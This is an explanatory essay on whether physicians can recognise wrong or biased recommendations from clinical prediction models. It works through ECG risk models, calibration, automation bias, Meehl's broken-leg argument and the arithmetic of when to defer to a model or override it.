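# Whether physicians can detect a biased or wrong AI recommendation when the model knows things they do not

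## What the physician sees, what the model sees, and what counts as an error

Hospitals use a growing number of computer models that estimate, from a patient's data, the chance that the patient has a disease or will soon suffer a harm such as cardiac arrest. Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a formula until it fits the records of many past patients. The output may be a box around a spot on an X-ray, a risk in per cent, or a written diagnosis. The physician normally makes the final decision, partly as a safeguard against wrong output. This safeguard works only if physicians can recognise wrong output, which is difficult when the model uses information they do not have.

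Suppose a cardiologist reads a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, as normal, while a model ranks it among the 2% with the highest risk of sudden cardiac death. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce such warnings, using ECGs from one Swedish region linked to death certificates. They tested it on 113,072 ECGs not used in training. Among the 2.2% that the model rated riskiest, sudden cardiac death followed within a year in 7.0% of cases, against about 0.6% overall. The usual marker of risk is a low reading on an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In 86.1% of the high-risk group, this measure either was not low or had not been taken.

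The cardiologist cannot settle who is right during the consultation, because a second look at the ECG will show the same tracing. Waiting to see what happens to the patient also reveals little. About 93 of every 100 patients whom the model flags will not die suddenly in the coming year, so one patient's survival does not show that the warning was wrong. Nor does a death prove the warning right, since some low-risk patients also die suddenly. The cardiologist and the model may both be correct, because a "normal" ECG is one without the abnormalities that cardiologists know to look for, and a patient with such an ECG can still be in danger.

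Obermeyer and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman who came to an emergency department after spells of light-headedness. Doctors found a dangerous heart rhythm, but an ultrasound showed normal pumping and her coronary arteries were clear. She died suddenly while waiting for a defibrillator. The model would have flagged an ECG from a routine visit four months before she came in. But the researchers chose her case in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many patients with the same score survived. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the general point that, while a decision is under way, we can't directly measure whether a person and a model together are doing better than either would alone, and can only work it out afterwards.

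### What the model may have that the physician lacks

An information gap is a difference between the patient information the model can use and the patient information the physician can use. Either may have the advantage. When the model does, it may have more data, find a pattern in data that both have, or weigh the same facts better. How far the physician can check the advice depends a good deal on which of these applies.

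In the simplest case, the model has more data than the physician. UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026) describes models that analyze health records as well as ECGs. A busy cardiologist reading an ECG has probably not read ten years of the patient's laboratory results. If the system names the item behind its warning, such as an abnormal potassium value from another hospital, the physician can check that the value is in the record and belongs to this patient. If it gives only an overall risk score, the physician has to search the whole record for the reason. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats unequal access to data as one reason a person and a model might do better together, and its simulations vary how much their inputs overlap. Both decision-makers in those simulations are linear regressions, so the results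 don't show whether a real physician would benefit.

When the model finds a pattern in data the physician can also see, its advice may be very easy to check or impossible to check. A radiologist who has missed a hairline fracture can usually see it once someone points to it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the difference with a maze. If a program says only that there is a way through, a person must solve the maze or take the program's word. If it also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds by following it with a finger. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that how the program reached the answer matters much less. They add that a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, if the model draws a box around a harmless shadow, the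 bone may still be fractured.

ECG risk models mostly use patterns that physicians have trouble seeing. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on ECGs from a regional US health system to predict death from any cause within a year. The network separated those who died from those who lived fairly well, even among ECGs that physicians had read as normal. About 21% of the normal ECGs it flagged at the chosen threshold were followed by death within the year. The researchers then showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of normal ECGs, matched for age and sex, and asked which patient in each pair had died. The cardiologists scored between 55% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%. After studying 240 other pairs with the answers attached, they scored between 50% and 75%. Every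 pair came from cases that the model had got right, so the test doesn't measure how the cardiologists would compare with it over all patients, but it does show that the pattern was hard to see, even with teaching.

Others have since repeated the basic prediction. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* covers 13 studies of this type from 2016 to 2025. Obermeyer and colleagues also tried to make the pattern visible by using a second network to redraw a low-risk patient's heartbeat step by step until the first network rated it high risk. One change was a slurred downstroke in aVL, one of the twelve views of the heart on a standard ECG. Cardiologists can see it once they know of it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had described it before.

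So advice that nobody can check may become partly checkable. A cardiologist who finds the slur has confirmed a feature of the tracing but still has to take the 7% on trust. The absence of a slur does not refute the warning either. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that predictive power is spread broadly across the twelve views, although the part that people can see is concentrated in aVL. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer suggests using the flag to decide who should have further tests, which does not require believing the model. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac-arrest specialist outside the project, says in the same article that much more research is needed before such findings guide the choice of patients for defibrillators.

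In the remaining case, the physician and the model have the same facts, but the model weighs them better. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compared physicians' decisions to test for a heart attack with the predictions of an ensemble of machine-learning models, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. The formula that best reproduced the physicians' decisions was much simpler than the one that best predicted the test results, and physicians gave too much weight to striking and typical symptoms such as chest pain. In a case like this, a physician can confirm every input, such as the patient's age, diabetes and jaw pain, but has no way to confirm the risk the model calculates from them.

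Listing the most influential inputs does not help much, because it describes how the model reached its answer without verifying the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanations allowed checking. Five did, and only in those five was it clear that the explanations had helped the person and model together outperform either alone. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and only one of the 29 tasks was medical, so this is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the effect in a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, makes a similar distinction. In mammography and colonoscopy, the clinician can easily inspect the flagged spot, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it.

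### Private information

Physicians also have private information, which never reaches the model. Mullainathan and Obermeyer mention how the patient looks and what the patient says. In their notation, X is what the record contains and Z is what only the physician observes. The patient's actual risk is b(X, Z), and the physician's estimate is h(X, Z). The physician errs to the extent that h differs from b. A difference between h and the model's estimate does not by itself show that the physician erred, because the model has only X and can at best give the average risk of all patients with the same record.

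Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Twenty of them look grey and are sweating, and their risk of a heart attack is 30%. The other 80 look well, and their risk is 5%, so the average across all 100 is 10%. A model that gives every patient 10% is right about the group, and a physician who gives one of the well-looking patients 5% is also right, although the two estimates differ by a factor of two. If looking well had no bearing on the risk, the same physician would be wrong, but would probably feel just as sure.

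Mullainathan and Obermeyer's main model did not use ECGs, which they had for only some of the patients. When they added the ECGs for those patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for every one of the highest-risk patients whom physicians had left untested. Some of the risk that physicians seemed to have neglected was therefore an overestimate by a model that lacked the ECGs physicians could see. But the missing ECGs did not explain all of it, because high-risk patients who went untested later had cardiac events at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines.

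The benefit of a second opinion depends on whether the two sides fail on the same patients. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person who is unsure whether their own information or the model's is better can still improve when the model's errors are negatively correlated with their own. This means the model tends to err low where the person errs high. A physician at the bedside would rarely have the data to know whether the errors are correlated this way.

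### Labels, rankings and probabilities

Developers score a model against a label, the recorded outcome or diagnosis that it learns to predict, but the label can itself be wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly. Suppose that 100 death certificates record sudden cardiac death, but 20 of those patients died of a stroke. A model that matches all 100 certificates is still wrong about 20 patients if the goal is to identify deaths that a defibrillator might have prevented.

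The Swedish ECG model learned from death certificates, so it could have learned their mistakes. Its developers tested it on a registry in Taiwan where staff had investigated the cause of each cardiac arrest. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. If two patients die and three live, there are six pairs to compare, and a model that gives the higher risk to the patient who died in five of the six has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. The Swedish model's AUC was 0.767 for arrests caused by a disturbed heart rhythm and 0.582, not far above chance, for arrests with other causes, such as lung or brain disease. This is fair evidence that the model had learned more than the certificates' mistakes, although it rests on 96 rhythm-related arrests.

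The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every risk it predicts does not change its AUC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If 1,000 patients each receive a risk of 7% and about 70 of them have the outcome, the model is well calibrated for that group. If only 35 do, its predicted risks are twice as high as they should be, even if it ranks patients well. The decision about a defibrillator depends on the size of the risk, so calibration matters a great deal here. The first draft of the Swedish study did not report calibration, and the researchers added it after a referee asked for it.

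### One wrong answer, or a model that is wrong regularly

A model may be wrong about one patient because an electrode slipped or because the patient is unusual. These errors are more or less random, and an attentive physician can catch them one by one when the advice can be checked. A systematically biased model errs in the same direction for an identifiable kind of patient, and each recommendation may look normal on its own.

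A model might estimate a 4% risk for a group of women whose true risk is 8%. Both figures are plausible for any one of them. A physician who sees 25 such women in a year should expect two events where the model predicts one, but about four in ten such physicians would see one event or none and have no reason to suspect the model. A hospital that pools records from 2,500 of these patients would find about 200 events where the model predicted 100, which would make the bias clear. Sánchez likewise observes that clinicians see hospital alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge their calibration.

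A good score against the records may hide a fault in the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Sánchez recounts a 2019 audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care and used past spending as its measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program passed over Black patients who needed the help. It predicted spending accurately, but its users could not see that spending had been chosen as the label.

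### Detection, override and automation bias

Detection means recognising that a particular recommendation, or a model's recommendations for a kind of patient, are wrong. Override means deciding against the recommendation, whether or not it was wrong. Hospitals can count overrides easily, but the count is an unreliable measure of vigilance because physicians also override recommendations that contain no error. For example, a physician may accept that a patient's risk is high and still decline to test because the patient is too frail for the treatment that would follow. A physician may also suspect an error and comply. Sánchez notes that negligence law exposes clinicians to liability both for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice.

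If a model gives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a physician rejects ten, the physician could have caught every error or rejected recommendations at random. Random rejection would remove, on average, one wrong recommendation and nine right ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. If a physician reads 80 of 100 scans correctly alone, but only 50 when each scan comes with a wrong suggestion, the 30 extra mistakes are a measure of the bias. In a mammography experiment with a simulated AI (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), even very experienced readers were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

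### Time, records and outcomes in practice

Detection is harder in ordinary practice than these examples suggest. Sánchez cites research finding that working memory holds about four items at once and that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruption and a heavy caseload. Physicians may also not have time during a visit to make a check that is possible in principle.

Records are also incomplete to varying degrees. In the Swedish data, only 22.5% of the sample had the ultrasound measure of pumping. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same predicted risk, US patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have a dangerous heart rhythm in their records. They attribute much of this difference to American hospitals' stronger financial incentives to look for such rhythms and record them. When a physician checks a warning against the record, what they find therefore depends partly on the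 habits of the people who filled it in.

Physicians also learn of some outcomes late, and of others never. Among Swedish patients who died suddenly after an ECG, the median time to death was 111 days, and the cardiologist who read the ECG might never hear of the death. When a urinary infection is suspected, the laboratory result often arrives when the course of antibiotics is nearly over. A physician who sends a patient home without a heart test has no test result to show whether that was a mistake. The records therefore contain results only for patients whom physicians chose to test, a problem researchers call selective labels. As a result, the physician gets no feedback on the patients she judged safe, and a model trained on test results has no examples of them.

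## What reasoning alone says about when to defer and when to override

A physician who seldom learns how her patients fared must still decide whether to follow a model when she disagrees with it. Psychologists faced a similar question long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. Grove and Meehl, who reviewed the evidence again in 1996, describe one as a formal method that uses an equation, a graph or a table to produce a probability. In the other, a clinician reaches a conclusion informally, "in the head".

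### Meehl's broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a formula based on a professor's age and habits gives a 90% chance that he will see a film tonight. His doctor then mentions that the professor broke his leg this morning and is in a cast. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and none of the few hundred people whose habits were used to build it had one.

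In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl advised clinicians to override a formula when the contrary fact is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Simple odds show why overriding should be rare. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go out tonight, the odds are nine to one. A new fact makes the odds even only if it is nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. A leg in a cast easily meets that threshold. But if a colleague saw the professor yawning at lunch, and yawning is twice as common among people who stay home, that evidence lowers the odds only to nine to two. The professor still has an 82% chance of going out, so anyone who overrides the formula because of the yawn will usually be wrong.

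Physicians sometimes learn an important fact that the model doesn't have. For example, a model may rate a patient's risk of serious bleeding as low, and the patient may then mention that she has been taking her husband's blood thinners. This is easy to confirm and greatly raises her risk.

Clinicians, however, find too many such facts. Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concluded in 1989 that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula introduced more errors than they corrected. One reason is that most patients have something unusual about them, even when each unusual fact is rare. If each of 100 unrelated oddities occurs in 1% of patients, 63% of patients have at least one. A physician who looks for an exception will usually find something, and she is most likely to look when she already disagrees with the model. The model may also have used the fact already, so if she raises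 a patient's risk because he has diabetes, she may be counting the diabetes twice.

A group's frequency is the best guide to one person's odds until someone has further facts about that person and knows how much they matter. Some psychologists rejected applying group frequencies to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Many physicians feel the same about their own patients. Allport was right that further facts about a person can change the odds. But, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied, a person forced to play Russian roulette once would still care whether the gun held one bullet or five.

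In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn Meehl's findings into what they call a golden rule: given the same evidence, a statistical formula predicts at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so. They limit the rule to social prediction, which includes much of what clinicians forecast about people. The main support is Grove and Meehl's 1996 review of 136 studies comparing people with formulas. The formula did clearly better in 64, the two did about equally well in another 64, and the people did better in eight. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite later reviews in which people who received an algorithm's advice mostly did worse than either the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better.

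This is a strong case for deference when the physician and the model have the same evidence. When their evidence differs, the rule does not settle whether to defer. The model may have ten years of laboratory results that the physician has not read, which favours the model even more, but the physician has heard about the husband's blood thinners.

### What a disagreement reveals

An invented example shows how much a physician can learn just from a model's disagreement with her. She chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 70% of cases, and the model is right in 85%. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether she is right or wrong. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows:

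| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 595 | 105 |
| Physician wrong | 255 | 45 |

The physician and the model disagree about 360 patients, or 36%. The model is right about 255 of these and the physician about 105, so the model is right in 71% of disagreements. If she always defers, she gets 850 patients right, compared with 700 on her own. If she could resolve every disagreement correctly, she would get 955 right. She would still get the other 45 wrong, because she and the model agree on the wrong diagnosis.

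Skilled overriding can therefore help at most 105 patients in 1,000. To help any of them, she needs a cue, something she notices that is more common when the model is wrong. Among the disagreements, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 255 to 105, so overriding on a cue that is only a little more common when the model is wrong does harm. Overriding helps only if the cue is more than 255/105, or 2.43, times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right.

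Suppose she overrides the model when the patient looks grey, and she sees greyness in 60% of the disagreements where the model is wrong and 30% of those where it is right. She corrects 63 wrong recommendations but overrides about 77 correct ones, so she does worse than if she had ignored the greyness. If she sees it in only 20% of the disagreements where the model is right, she overrides 51 correct recommendations and comes out 12 ahead. The two situations would feel much the same to her, because in both the model is wrong more often about grey patients than about others, and she will remember cases in which she was right to override.

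A true broken-leg case far exceeds the ratio of 2.43 but is uncommon. If such cases make up 10% of the disagreements where the model is wrong and almost none of the other disagreements, the physician corrects the model's error for about ten patients in 1,000. Meehl's advice is therefore safe, but it leaves most of the model's errors in place.

### Who is right and what to do

So far all mistakes have counted equally, but they rarely do in medicine. Suppose that missing a heart attack is five times as bad as ordering a needless test. The physician wants to test, the model recommends against it, and the model has its usual 71% chance of being right. If she follows the model, she has a 29% chance of missing a heart attack, which counts as five, so the expected harm is 1.46. If she tests, she has a 71% chance of ordering a needless test, which counts as one, so the expected harm is 0.71. She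 should test, even though the patient is probably not having a heart attack. If instead the model recommends the test and she would rather skip it, she should skip it only if her cue is more than twelve times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right.

In other cases, no fact about the disease would settle the disagreement. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A fictional AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with these drugs and fears another bleed. Guidelines leave the choice open. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the physician and the AI may both be partly right or both be wrong, and that the physician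 might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither had proposed.

If the physician decides to watch and wait because the patient would rather risk a clot than a bleed, she overrides the model without detecting an error in it. On sharing the decision with patients, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to ask them to arbitrate between rival authorities they have no means to assess. A patient can tell the physician how much she fears bleeding, but not whether the model has estimated the risk of bleeding correctly.

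### A kind of patient for whom the model is no better than chance

Now suppose that for some kind of patient, perhaps people with a pacemaker, the model is right only 50% of the time, while the physician is still right 70% of the time. Among 100 such patients, she is right and the model is wrong in 35 cases, and the reverse is true in 15. She is therefore right in 70% of their 50 disagreements, whereas before, the model was right in 71% of them. The disagreement looks the same on the screen in both situations. A physician who keeps deferring because the model is right 85% of the time in general does worse for these patients than she would without the model.

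She disagrees with the model more often about these patients, but the rate rises only from 36% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need about 95 such patients. If she sees 25 a year, that would take nearly four years, and she would have to know beforehand which patients to count.

A higher rate of disagreement also doesn't show whether the model or the physician has become less accurate. Suppose the model is still right 85% of the time for people with pacemakers, but the physician is now right only 50% of the time. They again disagree on half the patients, and the model is now right in 85% of the disagreements. The physician can't distinguish this case from the one in which the model has failed just by counting disagreements. If she learned who was right each time, she could tell that the model was failing after about a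 dozen disagreements, which would take about 25 patients. But as the Swedish deaths and the late urine results showed, this feedback often comes late or not at all.

The physician also lacks a reliable figure for her own accuracy. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, studied doctors who judged the risk of an abnormal birth at free checkups across China. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the average doctor wrongly flagged 23.6% of the couples whose pregnancies turned out normal, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Some flagged almost everybody and others almost nobody. The median doctor had made roughly 400 diagnoses, and only some of those pregnancies went wrong, so it is hard to estimate the share of bad outcomes that any one doctor caught.

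Feng and colleagues also warn that a model may look better than doctors when the doctors merely differ in caution. Suppose one doctor catches 50% of risky pregnancies and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, while a more cautious colleague catches 90% and wrongly flags 50%. On average, they catch 70% and wrongly flag 30%. A model that can be set to match either doctor might, at a setting in between, catch 78% while wrongly flagging the same 30%. The model beats their average even though it only matches each doctor at that doctor's own level of caution. A hospital would therefore be wrong to conclude from the average that its doctors should defer, since the gap can arise without the model having better information.

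### When both fail on the same patients

The assumption of independent errors is probably wrong. A blurred scan is hard for both physicians and models to read. Models also often learn from physicians' diagnoses, so they pick up mistakes that physicians share. The table keeps the physician's accuracy at 70% and the model's at 85%, and changes only how many of 1,000 patients both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Model right when they disagree | Diagnosis right when they agree | Most she could get right | Ratio a cue must exceed |
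|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 67% | 100% | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 45 (independent) | 360 | 71% | 93% | 955 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 250 | 80% | 87% | 900 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 150 | 100% | 82% | 850 | no cue helps |

The more the errors overlap, the less the physician can contribute. In the last row, she misdiagnoses every patient the model does, so she can do no better than defer. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right. When the errors never coincide, a diagnosis they agree on is certain to be right, but in the last row it is wrong 18% of the time, which is more often than the model is wrong overall. Pozzi and colleagues say most advice on the subject assumes that agreement is unproblematic. The table supports their criticism, because a physician who double-checks only when she and the model disagree will never recheck a patient they have both misdiagnosed.

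The philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that another physician should give an opinion whenever a diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and that the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. Suppose also that the second physician in the worked example is right 70% of the time, like the first, and that all three sets of errors are independent. If she sides with her colleague, the model still has a 51% chance of being right. If she sides with the model, its chance rises to 85%. So her opinion gives no reason to override the model in either case, if wrongly overriding it and wrongly deferring to it are equally harmful. Two physicians who trained at the same hospital probably share some errors, which would make their agreement even weaker evidence. But a second opinion would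 be very useful for the patients with pacemakers, because both physicians are better than the model at judging those cases.

### Leaning on the model for the right patients

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when a person with an algorithm can do better than either alone. They sort patients into types and assign the physician and the algorithm each an average error for every type. The physician's final error lies between those two errors, depending on how much weight she gives her own judgment.

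In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On their own they are off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.5. For two equally common kinds of patient, the doctors are off by 1.15 on the first and 0.35 on the second, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. If the doctors give their own judgment a weight of 25% for the first kind and 75% for the second, the average error falls to 0.45, lower than either achieves alone. The wrong weights can make the average error higher than either's alone. In another version, the doctors are off by 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.35 and 0.65. The doctors give their own judgment a weight of 90% for the first kind, where they are less accurate, and 10% for the second, and the average error is 0.79.

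Donahue and colleagues prove that no combination can beat both parties if one of them is at least as good for every kind of patient. They also prove that a constant weight never works, so a physician who always meets the model halfway cannot do better than the better of the two. Their general condition, for an algorithm that is at least as good on average, is

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

H and A are the average errors of the physician and the algorithm, and w is the weight she puts on her own judgment. For each kind of patient, δₐ is how far the algorithm's error is above its average, and δₕ is the same for the physician. The left side is what she loses by giving weight to her own judgment, which is less accurate on average. The right side is what she gains by giving herself more weight where the algorithm is unusually bad compared with her. In the successful example, the loss is 0.25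 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the gain is 0.175. The difference of 0.05 is the improvement from 0.5 to 0.45.

The physician and the model can both do worse on the same patients, such as those with blurred images, and their combination can still be more accurate than either alone if the gap between their errors varies enough from one kind of patient to another. But a combination that beats both can't reduce the physician's errors for every kind of patient. In the successful example, the error for one kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those patients mostly belong to one ethnic group, the hospital gets a better average while the added errors fall mainly on that group.

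These proofs assume that, for any kind of patient, the physician and the model together never have a lower error than the better of the two alone. But a physician may beat that limit if she rechecks the scan because of a warning and finds a fracture that the model had put in the wrong place. So the proofs apply best when she can't check the advice and can only decide how much weight to give it.

### Giving advice to someone with private information

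A hospital can also ask which recommendations a model should give to a physician who has information the model lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's framework, an algorithm uses the data X to recommend one of two actions, or gives no recommendation. The physician sees the recommendation and her own information U, which may overlap with X, and then decides. The framework assumes that a recommendation can change her decision only to the action it names. Under that assumption, all that matters in each case is what she would do without a recommendation and whether she complies when she gets one.

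They split the value of a set of recommendations into two parts. The triage effect is the result if the physician follows every recommendation exactly and otherwise decides as she would have without the system. The response effect is how much that result changes because she behaves differently. In the worked example, the triage effect of a model that always gives a recommendation is 850 correct diagnoses. If she uses the better of the two greyness cues to decide when to override the model, she corrects 63 wrong recommendations and overturns 51 correct ones, so the response effect is 12. With the weaker cue, it is about minus 14.

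Developers usually build a model to give the best recommendation, assuming it will be followed. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that such a model will rarely give the most helpful advice, because the physician needs help mainly where she would go wrong alone. Withholding advice can even lead to better decisions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have pacemakers and that the model is right about half of them, while it is right about 85% of the other 800. A physician who always complies gets 780 right. If the system gives no recommendation for the patients with pacemakers, and she is right about 70% of them as before, she gets 820 right. She doesn't have to detect the model's errors herself, but the designer has to know that the model does poorly on patients with pacemakers.

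McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea online by having people make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each. The most helpful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This shows that such gains are possible, but hiring imaginary applicants is very different from treating patients, and the researchers knew every applicant's true ability.

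A hospital that knew the correct diagnosis for all its past patients could fairly easily estimate the triage effect. The response effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how physicians react, and their reactions depend on the whole pattern of advice. If a model recommends a heart test for everybody, its recommendation for one patient means very little, and physicians will soon give it little weight. Old records can't show how physicians would respond to a system they have not yet used.

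### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied this question through the case of two equally competent people who disagree. On one influential view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. Arithmetic supports this when the two really are equals. For example, two physicians who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 42% of patients, and each is right in half of those cases. Neither can reasonably treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the other, rather than she, is wrong.

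Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, applied the idea to medical AI. In their central case, which Pozzi and colleagues discuss, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same patch of skin differently and with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since several expert clinicians' opinions probably went into training and testing the algorithm. They add that she can hardly judge how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing more about how it reaches its results.

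The argument has some merit, because the pooled opinion of several experts usually beats one expert's. But it holds only for patients like those the experts judged. If nearly all the training photographs showed pale skin, the algorithm has much less of that expertise to offer for a patient with dark skin, and its stated confidence may not drop accordingly. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions will also tend to repeat their mistakes, as in the lower rows of the table of overlapping errors. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that physician and algorithm can be considered peers at all, since they draw on different evidence and make different kinds of error.

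Physicians who disagree with each other can also compare their reasoning, but they can't do this with the model. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, describes how equally experienced physicians learn to explain their reasoning to one another and may find each other's errors that way. One of them may say, "I read it as normal, but I hadn't seen last year's scan", which settles the disagreement. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) considers the worst case, in which a model's result contradicts one reached by established methods and nobody can validate it. The paper leaves open how often this happens. The Swedish ECG model comes close to this case, since cardiologists can find the slurred downstroke in some tracings but can't confirm the risk.

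One way to treat the physician and the algorithm as peers is to average their estimates. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version in which each gives a probability to every possible diagnosis, and the hospital adds these up and rescales them. For the patient who looks well, whose record suggests a 10% risk of a heart attack, averaging would turn the physician's correct estimate of 5% into 7.5%. Averaging can also understate what the combined evidence supports. If each side starts from even odds and reaches 70% from entirely separate evidence, the evidence together supports about 84%, but the average is still 70%. To choose better weights, the hospital would have to know how much weight each side's information deserves for this kind of patient.

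### Experts and authorities

If the model is better than the physician, perhaps she should treat it as an expert. Pozzi and colleagues quote Bjerring and Busch (2021), who hold that a practitioner who fulfils her duty to believe what the evidence supports will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They worry about how this affects patients' part in the decision, but they think a physician who departs from the system has to justify doing so. The worked example supports their view, with 850 correct diagnoses against 700.

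The philosopher Arnon Keren (2007) says that an authority's opinion gives a person a reason to set aside her other evidence on the question. Taken literally, this means the sociologist should ignore the broken leg. Pozzi and colleagues object that an AI system's output is usually one piece of evidence to weigh against others, and that published claims of superior accuracy are often inflated. Still, if physicians see too many exceptions like the broken leg, a rule against looking for them may save more patients than it harms. In the worked example, the rule loses 12 correct diagnoses if the physician would otherwise have used the better greyness cue, and gains about 14 if she would have used the weaker one. For the patients with pacemakers, however, the rule is a mistake.

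Whether an AI system can be an authority at all has recently been disputed. Rico Hauswald argues that it can, because people can learn from an authority in other ways than by being told what it believes. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues (2024) argue that it can't, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. In their view, the authority is the system together with a person who has properly mastered it. The answer affects whom we may hold responsible, and perhaps what a patient may expect to have explained, but it gives a physician little help in deciding whether to defer. Even if Hauswald is right, she still needs to know whether the system is an authority on this kind of patient, and on Ferrario and colleagues' view she hasn't mastered the system until she knows where it fails.

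Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't follow their arguments. He listed five things she can use: the arguments as far as she can judge them, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the two experts, the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records. He warned that agreement adds nothing if the other experts merely repeat one expert's view. Similarly, a physician learns very little when two models trained on the same records give the same recommendation.

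The past record is probably the best guide on the list, because an outsider can sometimes check it. A person who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse comes on the predicted day, and a physician can in principle check a model's predictions of death the same way. But an astronomer's success with eclipses is no reason to trust his weather forecasts, and a model's success with emergency patients in general is only a weak reason to trust it about people with pacemakers. The physician is also in a worse position than Goldman's novice in one respect, because she is one of the two experts and has to judge her own record as well as the model's.

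### Accuracy, reliability and the patient at hand

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that careful testing of an AI system's accuracy matters more than an account of how it works. Many writers want a system to justify its recommendations before physicians rely on them, traditionally by explaining why the advice is reasonable in terms of the field's causes and principles. London argues against this requirement. Physicians prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Medicine also has a long history of plausible explanations for treatments that turned out not to help.

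This seems right about the choice between an accurate system that nobody can explain and an inaccurate one with a plausible explanation. But it leaves out that Meehl's sociologist could disregard the 90% because he knew the formula didn't include broken legs. A physician whose model uses ten years of free-text notes may not know whether any of them mentions the husband's blood thinners. If one does and the model has allowed for it, she counts the blood thinners twice when she overrides, and if none does, she is wrong to defer. A list of what the model used for this patient would help her, and that is much less than a theory of how the model works. She also can't tell from accuracy over all patients, however carefully tested, whether this patient belongs to a group for whom the model is no better than chance.

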